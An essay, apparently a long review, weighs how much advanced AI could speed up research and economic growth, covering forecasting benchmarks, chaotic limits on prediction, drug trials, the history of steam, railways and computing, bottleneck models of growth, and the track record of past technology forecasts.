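Amodei doubts that AI could fit a century of progress into a single year, because some experiments must be done in sequence. If a treatment needs eight six-month rounds of animal tests, those tests will take four years however clever the researcher is. But AI could still produce results much faster overall by working on many treatments at once. With enough laboratories, it could develop a thousand in the same four years.

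Clinical trials are an obvious difficulty, but Amodei argues that many are slow because the drugs barely work, so doctors need huge numbers of patients to detect any benefit. Statistical theory supports this, since the number of patients a trial needs is roughly proportional to $1/d^2$, where $d$ is the drug's effect relative to the natural variation between patients. A drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many patients.

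A smaller trial isn't always shorter, though. If a drug is supposed to prevent dementia over ten years, its makers need ten years to show that it does, unless they find an early sign that reliably predicts the outcome. Amodei accepts that this is a problem for anti-ageing drugs. He also cites the COVID vaccines, which won approval in nine months, but those trials were quick partly because the virus was spreading so fast.

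One commenter on LessWrong's copy of the essay thought Amodei was too cautious and asked how anyone could be confident that there is no way around these delays. Nobody can be, but that uncertainty doesn't support any particular faster speed. Amodei calls his figures guesses, and his company would profit if they were right. The five to ten years in his forecast begin only when an AI as capable as the one he describes exists, so current laboratory results cannot confirm or refute it.

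### Whether people are already near the limit

François Chollet doubts that intelligence can rise far above that of clever people, and his doubt would apply even if data were plentiful. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience into new skills. In posts from March 2026, which Noahpinion quotes, he compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder. Once the ball is nearly round, more work hardly changes it. He thinks clever people are close to the optimum but not quite at it. Machines have other advantages, such as speed and perfect memory, but he thinks people can get most of these from notebooks and computers.

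Learning efficiency does have a maximum, since nobody can learn more from an experiment than its results contain. But Chollet gives no measurement of how close people are to it. A maximum also wouldn't limit the total amount of work done, because firms could still run more machines. In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Towell agrees with Chollet that intelligence isn't a single quantity like height, but calls the rest of Chollet's post mostly wrong.

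Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, make a narrower prediction that is easier to test. They expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections. They think that in many tasks people are already close to the irreducible error, the part of a prediction's error that no forecaster could remove because the outcome depends on chance or on facts that nobody can measure.

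The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting error, makes the idea precise. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event's true chance is $q$ and a forecaster says $p$, the average score is

$$(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

A perfect forecaster says exactly $q$, which removes the first term and leaves only the second, the irreducible error. For a candidate with a 70% chance of winning, that error is 0.21. A forecaster who wrongly says 60% scores 0.22 on average, only slightly worse than the perfect forecaster.

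The weak point in this argument is that the "true chance" depends on what a forecaster can find out. A candidate with a 70% chance based on the polls may have a 90% chance based on better local information, and for a forecaster with that information the irreducible error is only 0.09. By reading far more than any person, an AI could therefore reduce an error that had looked irreducible. But it could not do this if the missing facts don't exist yet, for example because voters haven't decided.

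In a chaotic system, even much better information helps surprisingly little. Suppose that the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. The forecast stays useful for

$$T = 2\log_2\!\left(\frac{E}{e}\right)\ \text{days}$$

where $e$ is the error in the first measurements and $E$ is the largest error that people can tolerate. Measuring a thousand times as precisely allows about ten more doublings, which adds 20 days. Measuring a million times as precisely adds 40 days. To add a year, meteorologists would need measurements about $10^{55}$ times as precise.

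The real atmosphere may be even harder to predict. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that errors in small swirls of air grow faster than errors in large ones, so each gain in precision extends the forecast by less than the last. If the first improvement adds two days and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total can never reach four days, however many improvements follow. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that weather forecasts become random at about 15 days.

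### Why AI might achieve a great deal anyway

Some sceptics argue that hard computational problems would keep even a very intelligent machine weak. A driver who has to visit ten towns can choose among 181,440 round trips, and with 20 towns there are about 60 quadrillion. If a computer that checks every route can handle at most 20 towns, one a thousand times as fast can handle only 22. If most useful problems are like this, AI will do only slightly better than people.

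The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, answers that people rarely need a perfect solution to the hardest version of a problem. By 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. People can also change the problem. Warehouse robots steer worse than people, so owners put barcodes on the floor to show the robots where they are. Changing the problem also helps with some kinds of chaos, because a farmer who can irrigate has less need to know whether it will rain in three weeks.

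Protein folding is a good test of Gwern's argument. The software engineer Ramez Naam had used it as an example of a problem whose difficulty rises too steeply for computers. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, has since predicted the shapes of many proteins well without simulating every atom, and its creators won a Nobel Prize in 2024. Gwern's argument rebuts a supposed proof that AI must be weak, but it doesn't show how strong AI will be. Good approximations exist for delivery routes and apparently for proteins, but there may be none for next year's weather.

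Even if Chollet is right, Noah Smith expects large gains from combining intelligence with a computer's speed and memory, not only from making more copies. One of his examples is Zeiss, a German company that makes mirrors for the machines that print advanced chips. If such a mirror were the size of Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimetre high. No employee could explain how Zeiss does this, because the skill consists of countless small tricks that different people use, often without noticing. Smith suggests that AI could learn these tricks from cameras and sensors around a factory and then propose improvements, which would help weaker firms catch up. This is plausible, but he names no factory where it has happened, and each proposed change would still take time to try.

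Smith also suggests that nature may contain "cloud laws", patterns too complicated for people to write down but regular enough for AI to use. Linguists never reduced language to simple rules, yet chatbots write fluently. AlphaFold may be another case. Smith hopes that economics and turbulent air follow such laws too, but if they are mostly chaotic, AI will have much less to find.

### Whether smarter AI would keep making itself smarter

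None of these gains requires AI to become ever more intelligent by redesigning itself. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that philosophers who expect this have not justified their assumptions about how intelligence would grow. David Chalmers, for example, assumes that each increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence is that Alan Turing was only somewhat more capable than an average person but helped create the computer.

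Thorstad replies that Turing worked at the start of the field, when the easy discoveries were still available. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer, so intelligence and design ability are different. This is a strong objection to Chalmers's example, because one early success cannot show that the same ratio would hold through a thousandfold increase.

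Thorstad also thinks intelligence rises much more slowly than computing power. He cites research by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. How discouraging this is depends on the units. On the chess rating scale, every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. In weather prediction, a linear gain means forecasts that reach only a few days further ahead.

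In a model that Naam published, the intelligence that successive AI systems can reach depends heavily on computing power. The model assumes that a designer with an intelligence of 1 can build a system with an intelligence of 2, and that difficulty rises with the square of the intelligence wanted. A designer with intelligence $x$ can then build a system with intelligence $2\sqrt{x}$. Successive systems reach 2, 2.8, 3.4 and 3.7, and never pass 4. Gwern objects that Naam holds computing power fixed. If computing power doubles with each generation, the same model gives 2, 4, 8 and 16, with no ceiling.

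Computing power cannot double for ever, and Thorstad points out that a single slow component can delay the whole process. His case is convincing against an explosion that continues until machines are thousands of times as intelligent as people, but much weaker against the claim that AI could speed up its own development for several years and then slow down. Amodei expects something like this because he thinks other limits would soon matter more than intelligence.

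### AI against expert forecasters

Forecasting is the best available test of Narayanan and Kapoor's claim. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly compares a team of its professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' scores relative to the professionals, with zero meaning that the two teams did equally well.

| Period | Bot team's score | Did the professionals win by a statistically significant margin? |
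|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The teams now perform too similarly to tell which is better, although four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. Metaculus runs these contests on events that have not yet happened. When developers instead test AI on past events, it may already have seen the answers, and *AI forecasting in 2026* gives this as a reason to doubt many claims of AI superiority.

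A second test had a similar result. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptionally good forecasting records. The institute's earlier *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best AI model and 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). The human comparison is weaker than in the first test because the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to estimate how they would do on newer questions.

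Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that these superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, even though teams do better. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer. It also suspects that AI systems copy the prediction-market prices that the test gives them, since one earlier model's forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with those prices. Dominus (2026) calculates in *The Copier Line* that by August none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had reliably beaten the prices. The superforecasters had not done so either, so the market questions are a poor way to distinguish good judgement from copying.

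In September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. According to Hindustan Times, the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and the contest covered only four months. The newspaper also reports that a developer at the AI forecasting company Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi.

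Profits like these show that AI can find mispriced bets, but not that its judgement is better than an expert's. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that the developer told him he could not repeat the feat because his AI had already taken the easy money. Alexander adds that AI can bet on hundreds of markets a week, far more than a person has time to study. A forecaster who works with Preseen writes in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that AI's judgement is generally worse than people's, but that it can do a week's research in half an hour. One of Preseen's bots read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question. This is good support for Smith's view that AI can gain from speed and thoroughness without being wiser than people.

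Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, because AI has caught up with the best human forecasters without clearly passing them. *AI is Not Normal Technology* prematurely lists it among predictions that events have refuted or soon will refute. But AI closed a large gap in about a year, and it is too early to tell whether it will now level off. Alexander expects the answer to be clear within two years. If AI moves well beyond the best human teams, that will show that people were not near the irreducible error.

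Most of these tests also cover short, simple questions, but governments and firms often want to know what would happen if they changed a policy. AI did significantly worse on such questions about a year before Alexander wrote *The AI Forecasting Agenda* in November 2026. Nobody has yet shown that AI can make good forecasts decades ahead.

### Weather, mathematics and medicine

AI has improved weather forecasts without removing the limit that chaos sets on how far ahead they can reach. Google DeepMind reported in 2023 that its GraphCast model beat the main physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on about 90% of measures, up to ten days ahead, and produced a forecast in less than a minute. The Centre, which has no AI product to sell, began running its own AI model alongside the older one in February 2025. These models learn from decades of past weather,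 so they get more out of measurements that meteorologists already have. They produce better forecasts with much less computing power, but no weather service can predict whether it will rain on a particular day two months from now.

Mathematics suits AI far better, because a mathematician doesn't have to wait for cells to grow, and others can check a proof. Smith reports that, besides the Jacobian conjecture, AI has solved an important problem in quantum cryptography and can now solve many of the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős almost easily. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #196* (2026), reports that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpöge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

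A blogger's report is weak evidence for such a large claim. Mowshowitz adds that the proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that Anthropic has used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Independent mathematicians could run that check, but they would also have to confirm that the formal statement matches the Riemann hypothesis.

Even the lesser results make it hard to believe that people were already near the limit in mathematics. Chollet could answer that AI succeeded through speed and memory, with no greater intelligence than a good mathematician's. He may be right, but then a ceiling on intelligence does little to limit what AI can achieve. The practical returns are a separate question, since a theorem about polynomials doesn't by itself lead to a cure or a new machine.

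Even when AI produces ideas quickly, laboratory scientists still have to test them with slow experiments. In 2025 Google tested its AI co-scientist, a research assistant, on a question about how pieces of DNA spread between bacteria. In two days it proposed the explanation that a team at Imperial College London had reached after about a decade but not yet published. The comparison overstates the AI's achievement, because the team's earlier papers contained part of the answer. The team had also needed experiments to confirm that the explanation was right.

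Drug research has the same problem on a longer timescale. Insilico Medicine used AI to design rentosertib, a drug for a fatal disease that scars the lungs, and says it took about 18 months to go from a biological target to a candidate drug. Tests on people then took years. In a trial of 71 patients that *Nature Medicine* published in 2025, those on the highest dose gained about 98 millilitres of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost about 20. The trial was randomised, so it is much better evidence than the company's account of its own speed. But Insilico ran it, and each group had fewer than 20 patients, so only a larger and longer trial can show how well the drug works.

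Suppose a typical drug takes four years to discover and test on animals and another six to test on people. If AI eliminated the first four years, patients would still wait six years. AI could help more by choosing drugs that are more likely to work. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If half succeeded instead, the same number of trials would produce five times as many treatments, though each would still take six years to test.

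## How much past inventions raised output, and why bottlenecks matter

Slow drug trials limit how much patients benefit from faster drug discovery, and slow steps can similarly limit a whole economy. By most estimates from economic historians, even the most famous earlier inventions added less than two percentage points a year to economic growth, and usually less than one.

### What steam, electricity and computing added

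Growth accounting splits an economy's growth among its causes. Economists multiply the growth of each input by the share of income that it earns, and count whatever growth is left over as total factor productivity. To find how much one technology adds to growth in output per hour, they add two terms:

$$\text{contribution} = s\,g_K + v\,g_A$$

Here $s$ is the share of national income that comes from the new machines, and $g_K$ is the growth in the amount of that machinery per hour worked. $v$ is the share of the economy's output produced by the industry that makes the machines, and $g_A$ is that industry's productivity growth. If 4% of national income comes from computers and computing equipment per hour worked grows by 15% a year, computers add 0.6 percentage points. If computer makers produce 2% of output and their productivity grows by 10% a year, that adds another 0.2 points.

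*Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) applied this method to Britain, estimating the productivity term from the falling cost of steam power. Between 1870 and 1910, the yearly cost of one horsepower in a textile mill fell from £7.9 to £4.0 at 1900 prices. Britain had about 9.7 million steam horsepower by 1910, so the lower cost saved £37.7 million a year, or 1.84% of GDP. Spread over 40 years, that is only 0.05 percentage points a year.

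The coal a steam engine needed to produce a given amount of power fell from 30 pounds before James Watt's engine to 2 pounds in the early twentieth century. But steam engines spread slowly. In 1830, six decades after Watt's patent, they made up about 1.5% of Britain's capital and supplied no more power than water did. Even in 1870, mining and cotton used almost half of all steam power. Crafts (2004) concludes that steam had its greatest effect on growth about a hundred years after Watt's invention.

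| Technology | Country and period | Points added to yearly growth in output per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Steam | Britain, 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| Steam | Britain, 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| Steam | Britain, 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| Steam | Britain, 1850–1870 | 0.41 |
| Steam | Britain, 1870–1910 | 0.31 |
| Railways (farm freight only) | United States, 1830–1890 | about 0.05 |
| Electric motors in factories | United States, 1919–1929 | about 0.6 |
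| Computing and communications | United States, 1974–1990 | 0.68 |
| Computing and communications | United States, 1996–2001 | about 1.8 |

The steam figures are Crafts's, and the computing figures come from Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, then economists at the Federal Reserve. The electricity figure is a rough calculation based on Paul David's estimate that electric motors accounted for about half of the five-point rise in manufacturing's productivity growth in the 1920s, when manufacturing was about a quarter of the economy. It leaves out power stations and everything electricity did in homes.

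The rows are not fully comparable. American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, which Crafts estimates adds nearly 0.2 points to the figure for 1974–90. Without this adjustment, computing's contribution would still be slightly larger than steam's at its peak. The steam and computing figures also omit the gains that firms made by reorganising their work, while the electricity figure consists largely of such gains. Crafts adds that these figures don't show how much slower growth would have been without each invention, because people would have invested in something else.

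Small yearly contributions add up, and steam's raised British output per hour by a total of about 23% between 1850 and 1910. But if AI added ten percentage points a year to growth, its effect would be more than five times as large as that of computing in its best years. *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001) finds that computers were already making a relatively large contribution before 1995, when many economists were puzzled that they could not see one. Crafts suspects that these economists had expected too much.

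### How much railways mattered

The railway figure in the table comes from *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964), in which the economic historian Robert Fogel estimated how much more it would have cost to move America's goods in 1890 by river, canal and wagon. He called this extra cost the social saving of the railways. For farm goods it was about 2.7% of national output, or roughly a year of ordinary economic growth. Fogel concluded that railways had not been indispensable.

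A social saving assumes that farmers would have grown the same crops in the same places and paid more to ship them. In reality some land was worth farming only because a railway ran nearby. Dave Donaldson and Richard Hornbeck (2016), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth: A "Market Access" Approach*, therefore measured how cheaply each county could reach buyers everywhere else:

$$\text{MA}_o = \sum_d \tau_{od}^{-\theta} N_d$$

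The market access of county $o$ is the sum of the populations $N_d$ of all other counties, with each counting for less the more it costs ($\tau_{od}$) to ship goods there. The exponent $\theta$ sets how strongly cost discourages trade. As the railways grew, farmland rose in value where market access improved. Donaldson and Hornbeck used that relationship to estimate the effect of removing every railway in 1890. Farmland would have lost about 60% of its value, and the yearly loss would have been 3.2% of national output.

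This is only slightly more than Fogel's figure. But Fogel thought new canals could have made up for a good part of the loss, while Donaldson and Hornbeck find they would have made up for very little of it.

A later study by Hornbeck and Martin Rotemberg, *Growth Off the Rails*, estimates that American productivity in 1890 would have been about a quarter lower without railways. That is roughly half a percentage point of growth a year, ten times the figure in the table. The estimate is larger because the study looks at manufacturing and allows for counties where factories were too small, meaning that an extra dollar of labour and materials produced well over a dollar of goods. Railways let these factories expand, so the economy gained much more than the savings on freight.

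The larger estimate depends on how badly the economy had been using its resources, which is hard to measure for the nineteenth century. But it shows what an estimate based only on cost savings can miss. An estimate of AI's effect that counts only the hours saved on existing tasks has the same limitation as Fogel's.

### When light became almost free

Artificial light improved far more than transport did. In *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1996), William Nordhaus calculated how long an ordinary worker had to work to buy 1,000 lumen-hours, roughly the light an old 75-watt bulb gives in an hour. The time fell from more than five hours with tallow candles in 1800 to less than half a second with a compact fluorescent bulb in 1992, a factor of about 45,000.

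Suppose a household in 1800 spent 1% of its income on candles. If it wanted no more light than it already had, free light would have made it only 1% richer. But Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson found that the average person in Britain used about 6,500 times as much light in 2000 as in 1800. The value of cheaper light therefore depends on how useful the extra light was, and the same problem comes up whenever one part of an economy improves much faster than the rest.

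### Why slow tasks can decide the total

Imagine that a report takes an analyst ten hours, five to draft and five to check. A machine that drafts 100 times as fast cuts the drafting to three minutes. The analyst still needs five hours to check each report, so he can produce only about twice as many as before. In general, if a share $s$ of the work becomes $k$ times faster, each unit of output takes $(1-s) + s/k$ of the time it used to, and output rises by a factor of

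$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/k}$$

With $s = 0.5$ and $k = 100$, this is 1.98. Even an infinitely fast machine could only double output. Computer engineers call this formula Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program will run if they speed up part of it.

The formula assumes fixed proportions, meaning that every report needs the same amounts of drafting and checking. Economists often assume instead that people can use more of whatever has become cheap in place of what has not. In the Cobb-Douglas case, named after the economists who popularised it, output is

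$$Y = X_1^{\,s}\,X_2^{\,1-s}$$

where $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the amounts of the two tasks. If the same workers do 100 times as much of $X_1$ and the same amount of $X_2$, output rises by a factor of $k^s$, or ten when $s$ is one half. For the analyst, this would mean that a hundred times as much drafting with no extra checking was worth as much as ten times the number of finished reports. That seems implausible for reports but less so for designing drugs, where chemists can test a great many more candidates on a computer and take fewer to the laboratory.

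| Share of work made 100 times faster | Output, fixed proportions | Output, Cobb-Douglas | Output, fixed proportions and an infinitely fast machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 10 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 9 times | 63 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 50 times | 95 times | 100 times |
| 100% | 100 times | 100 times | no limit |

With a machine 100 times as fast, output in the two cases differs most, by a factor of about eight, when machines do around 80% of the work. The difference disappears when they do all of it. With fixed proportions, going from 90% to 99% of the work multiplies output by more than five, even though the machine is no faster. Output could therefore change little for years while AI took over most tasks, and then grow very quickly as it took over the rest.

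For light, Cobb-Douglas turns the 45,000-fold improvement and the 1% share into a gain of about 11%, compared with 1% under fixed proportions.

Economists call the ease of switching between tasks the elasticity of substitution. It is zero for fixed proportions and one for Cobb-Douglas. Much of the dispute about AI and growth is about the value of this elasticity and how close $s$ can get to one.

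### Acemoglu's estimate

Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* gives the best-known low estimate of AI's effect on productivity. He estimated that AI could affect tasks making up about 20% of the economy's work, weighted by value, and that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of that work within ten years. AI would cut the labour cost of those tasks by 27%, and labour made up a little over half of their total cost. Multiplying these four numbers gives an increase in total factor productivity of about 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Acemoglu lowered this to about 0.53% to allow for harder tasks, on which he expected AI to save less.

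The multiplication follows from a standard result that a small cost saving raises productivity in proportion to the share of the economy it affects. Bottlenecks hardly change the answer at this scale, so Acemoglu's result is small because his inputs are small. With those inputs, productivity rises by about 0.67% under fixed proportions and about 0.72% under Cobb-Douglas.

Those inputs are now the weakest part of the estimate. The 23% came from a study of when firms would profit from building computer vision systems for visual inspection, which is a very different purchase from a chatbot rented by the month. The 27% came from experiments with early chatbots on writing and customer service. If AI could affect half of all work, firms used it for half of that, and it cut labour costs by 40%, the same multiplication would give about 5% over the decade, or half a point a year. Philippe Aghion and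 Simon Bunel disputed some of Acemoglu's choices and arrived at 0.7 points a year, according to the Jones and Tonetti paper discussed below.

Acemoglu also left out new products and any effect of AI on research, though these omissions matter less over a single decade. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, object to adding up the effects of automating tasks as if they were independent. When a machine takes over one task, a worker can concentrate on the others and do them better, so automating one task changes what firms gain from automating the next. They conclude that measures which add up the tasks AI could affect will overstate how many workers it displaces. Firms may also have to automate several tasks together before automating any of them is profitable, even if AI improves smoothly.

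Other published estimates are much higher than Acemoglu's. In one scenario in an Anthropic paper, GDP in 2030 is 8.3% higher than it would otherwise be. The paper matches this scenario to 2023 forecasts by banks and consultancies, including one that AI would add about 1.5 points to annual labour productivity growth. That would make AI's effect close to that of computing in the late 1990s, while Aghion and Bunel's figure matches computing's effect in 1974–90. None of these estimates assumes that AI does most of the economy's work.

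### The weak-link models

Charles Jones, who co-wrote the study of whether ideas are getting harder to find, expects large gains from AI only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the slow tasks he calls weak links. Computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, for example, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert (*A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones, 2026).

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put numbers on this idea. They set the elasticity of substitution at 0.3, fairly close to fixed proportions, and ask what would happen if machines did some tasks infinitely well while the output of every other task stayed the same. Output would then rise by a factor of

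$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

where $\sigma$ is the elasticity and $s$ is the share of GDP that now pays for those tasks. Software is about 2% of GDP, so infinitely good software would raise output by less than 1%, or by 2% if the elasticity were a half. If AI did half of all human work infinitely well, a third of GDP, output would rise by only 18%.

The 18% gain seems far too low as a long-run figure, because the calculation leaves out any new work the displaced workers might do. If they moved into the remaining human jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the number of workers in those jobs would double. With the same elasticity and no extra machinery, output would then rise by nearly half. If investment later doubled the machinery for the remaining tasks too, output would be about 2.4 times its old level. Retraining accountants as nurses or electricians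 would take years, so the 18% is best read as the gain before anyone changes jobs.

Jones and Tonetti cite computers' share of income as evidence that the elasticity of substitution is low. A chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of American business income that goes to the owners of computers fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If people could easily have replaced other things with cheap computing, that share should have held steady or risen.

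The fall in computing's share of income supports Jones and Tonetti, but its size is hard to interpret. With an elasticity of 0.3, a tenfold fall in the price of computing would cut its share by about 80% if computers kept doing the same tasks. The share fell by only about 30%, even though computing has become far more than ten times cheaper since 2000. Jones and Tonetti's model can explain this, because firms kept giving computers new tasks, which pushed the share back up. But an elasticity closer to one and fewer new tasks could produce the same figures. They also cite studies of how easily firms substitute machines for workers, most of which find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7.

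Their history of automation is the more original part of the paper. They estimate that machines' productivity at their tasks has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's productivity at theirs. Growth therefore came mainly from moving tasks from people to machines. If American business had automated no more tasks after 1950, it would have lost 87% of its later growth in total factor productivity, even if machines had improved just as much.

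Jones and Tonetti measured how many tasks firms had automated in each decade by asking ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge them one by one. They call this a "heroic measurement", and their results depend heavily on it. If the true rate of automation were half what ChatGPT reported, the gap between machines and people across American business would shrink from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

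They then simulate two futures. In the first, automation continues as it has across American business, growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on the old trend. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2%, approaches 10% by 2040, and becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. No real economy can have infinite income, so this result mainly shows that the model stops being useful at about that point.

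If 3% of tasks can never be automated, growth in both simulations eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve at those tasks. In the slower simulation, though, growth looks the same for the next 75 years with or without such tasks, so nobody could tell until then whether they existed.

### When fast automation overcomes bottlenecks

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds much faster growth in a model that also contains bottlenecks. The model divides research into sectors that help one another, so that better software speeds up chip research and better chips speed up software research. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth explodes if these two kinds of feedback together are stronger than the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. In a simple simulation based on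 recent trends in AI, fully automating software research and 5% of research elsewhere leads to infinite growth within six years.

Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent rapid growth if machines take over the remaining tasks quickly enough. Under the fixed-proportions formula, if machines do their share of the work at almost no cost, output doubles every time the share that still needs people halves. By Jones and Tonetti's measure, American business has automated about 1.7% of its remaining human tasks each year since 1950, which halves them every 41 years. The computer industry has automated about 4% a year, which halves them every 17 years. For automation to produce growth of 30% a year, the share would have to halve about every two and a half years, roughly 15 times as fast as it has in American business.

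Economists and AI researchers therefore disagree more about this rate than about the formula. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the gap between the two groups to different views of weak links. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) finds much of Jones's reasoning sensible but still expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, because it expects automation much sooner than Jones does. Nothing in the record since 1950 supports a fifteenfold speed-up, but the record is weak evidence that one is impossible, because it includes no machine that could learn a new office job from written instructions.

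The six-year result has a similar weakness. It assumes fully automated software research, and whether AI can do all of that work is disputed. Trammell and Korinek are more cautious, concluding in their review that automating research might not transform growth unless machines also took over production.

Physical work may be the slowest to automate. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, gives a numerical example in which a physical task takes ten million times as much computing as a mental one. If computing power grows by 22% a year, machines could do all the mental work after about 12 years and all the physical work only after 92. The ratio is a rough guess and the growth rate is low. If computing power doubled every year, machines could do all the physical work after about 27 years. Even then, the need for people to do physical work would limit output for more than two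 decades after machines could do all the mental work.

### From faster tasks to national output

Software development offers the best current evidence on bottlenecks, because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records of their work. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, points out that a developer who writes code twice as fast still has to attend meetings, coordinate with the team and wait for colleagues to review the code. In work that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads.

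These figures fit the fixed-proportions formula if coding takes up about 36% of the work of releasing a program, and fit Cobb-Douglas equally well if it takes up about 25%. Both shares are plausible, so the study is good evidence that bottlenecks exist but does not show how severe they are. Coding activity is also an imperfect measure, because AI tends to write long programs and developers may save their work more often when using it.

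The flat downloads suggest a limit outside the software firms. People have limited time to try new programs, and many of the extra releases may be of little use. But a firm that builds a program for its own staff may benefit a great deal without adding any downloads.

In early 2025, Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming used survey data to estimate that generative AI was saving 1.4% of all American working hours, counting the hours of people who did not use it. They calculated that this could raise productivity by about 1.1%. Such estimates depend on workers' guesses about how long a task would have taken without AI, and on what they do with the time they save.

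Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard compared workers in Denmark who had adopted chatbots with similar workers who had not. They found rapid adoption but only small effects on earnings and recorded hours (Ruan 2026, *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*). This makes a large early effect on output less likely, because firms whose workers had become much more productive would probably have changed their hiring or pay. Output could still have risen, since staff could have produced more in the same hours for the same pay.

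National statistics are consistent with AI having either a modest effect or none. American productivity has grown about 0.7 percentage points a year faster since 2019 than it did between 2007 and 2019. AI would already match computing's contribution in 1974–90 if it had caused the whole difference, but the improvement began well before ChatGPT. Growth in the year to the third quarter of 2026 was also no faster than the average since 2019, even though far more firms were using much better AI. A single year's figure is unreliable, however, because the half-point revision to growth in 2024 was larger than the yearly effect Acemoglu predicted.

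## How accurate technology forecasts have been

Economists' estimates of how AI will affect output are forecasts, whether they use growth models or add up tasks. Several researchers have checked old collections of technology forecasts and counted how many came true. They found accuracy ranging from about 3% for one futurist to what the assessors called "quite high" for a set of military forecasts. The results differ partly because the assessors chose different forecasters and partly because they used different standards for whether a forecast came true.

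### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. The book became a standard work of professional futurism. Richard Albright checked the list in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). Eight experts rated each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made them wonder what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. A 3 meant the innovation had not happened yet. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or better.

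Luke Muehlhauser's *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016) reports that about 45% of the forecasts passed expert evaluation. The experts gave their best ratings to forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes and the many uses of lasers. They gave their worst to forecasts of human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives and cheap defences against ballistic missiles. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were right, compared with half or fewer in each of the other eight fields, which included health, materials and aerospace.

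Kahn and Wiener's forecasts were much more accurate in computing than in other fields. That looks encouraging for people who forecast the progress of AI, which is a computing technology, but many of the gains they expect from it would come in medicine, manufacturing and energy. Kahn and Wiener also correctly predicted that businesses everywhere would use computers, but no one could tell from that forecast how much more those businesses would produce.

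Kahn and Wiener were far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their main list, which is ambiguous. Muehlhauser interprets this using their second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called "even money bets, give or take a factor of five". Odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 correspond to probabilities between 17% and 83%, so Kahn and Wiener must have given the innovations on the main list a probability above 83%.

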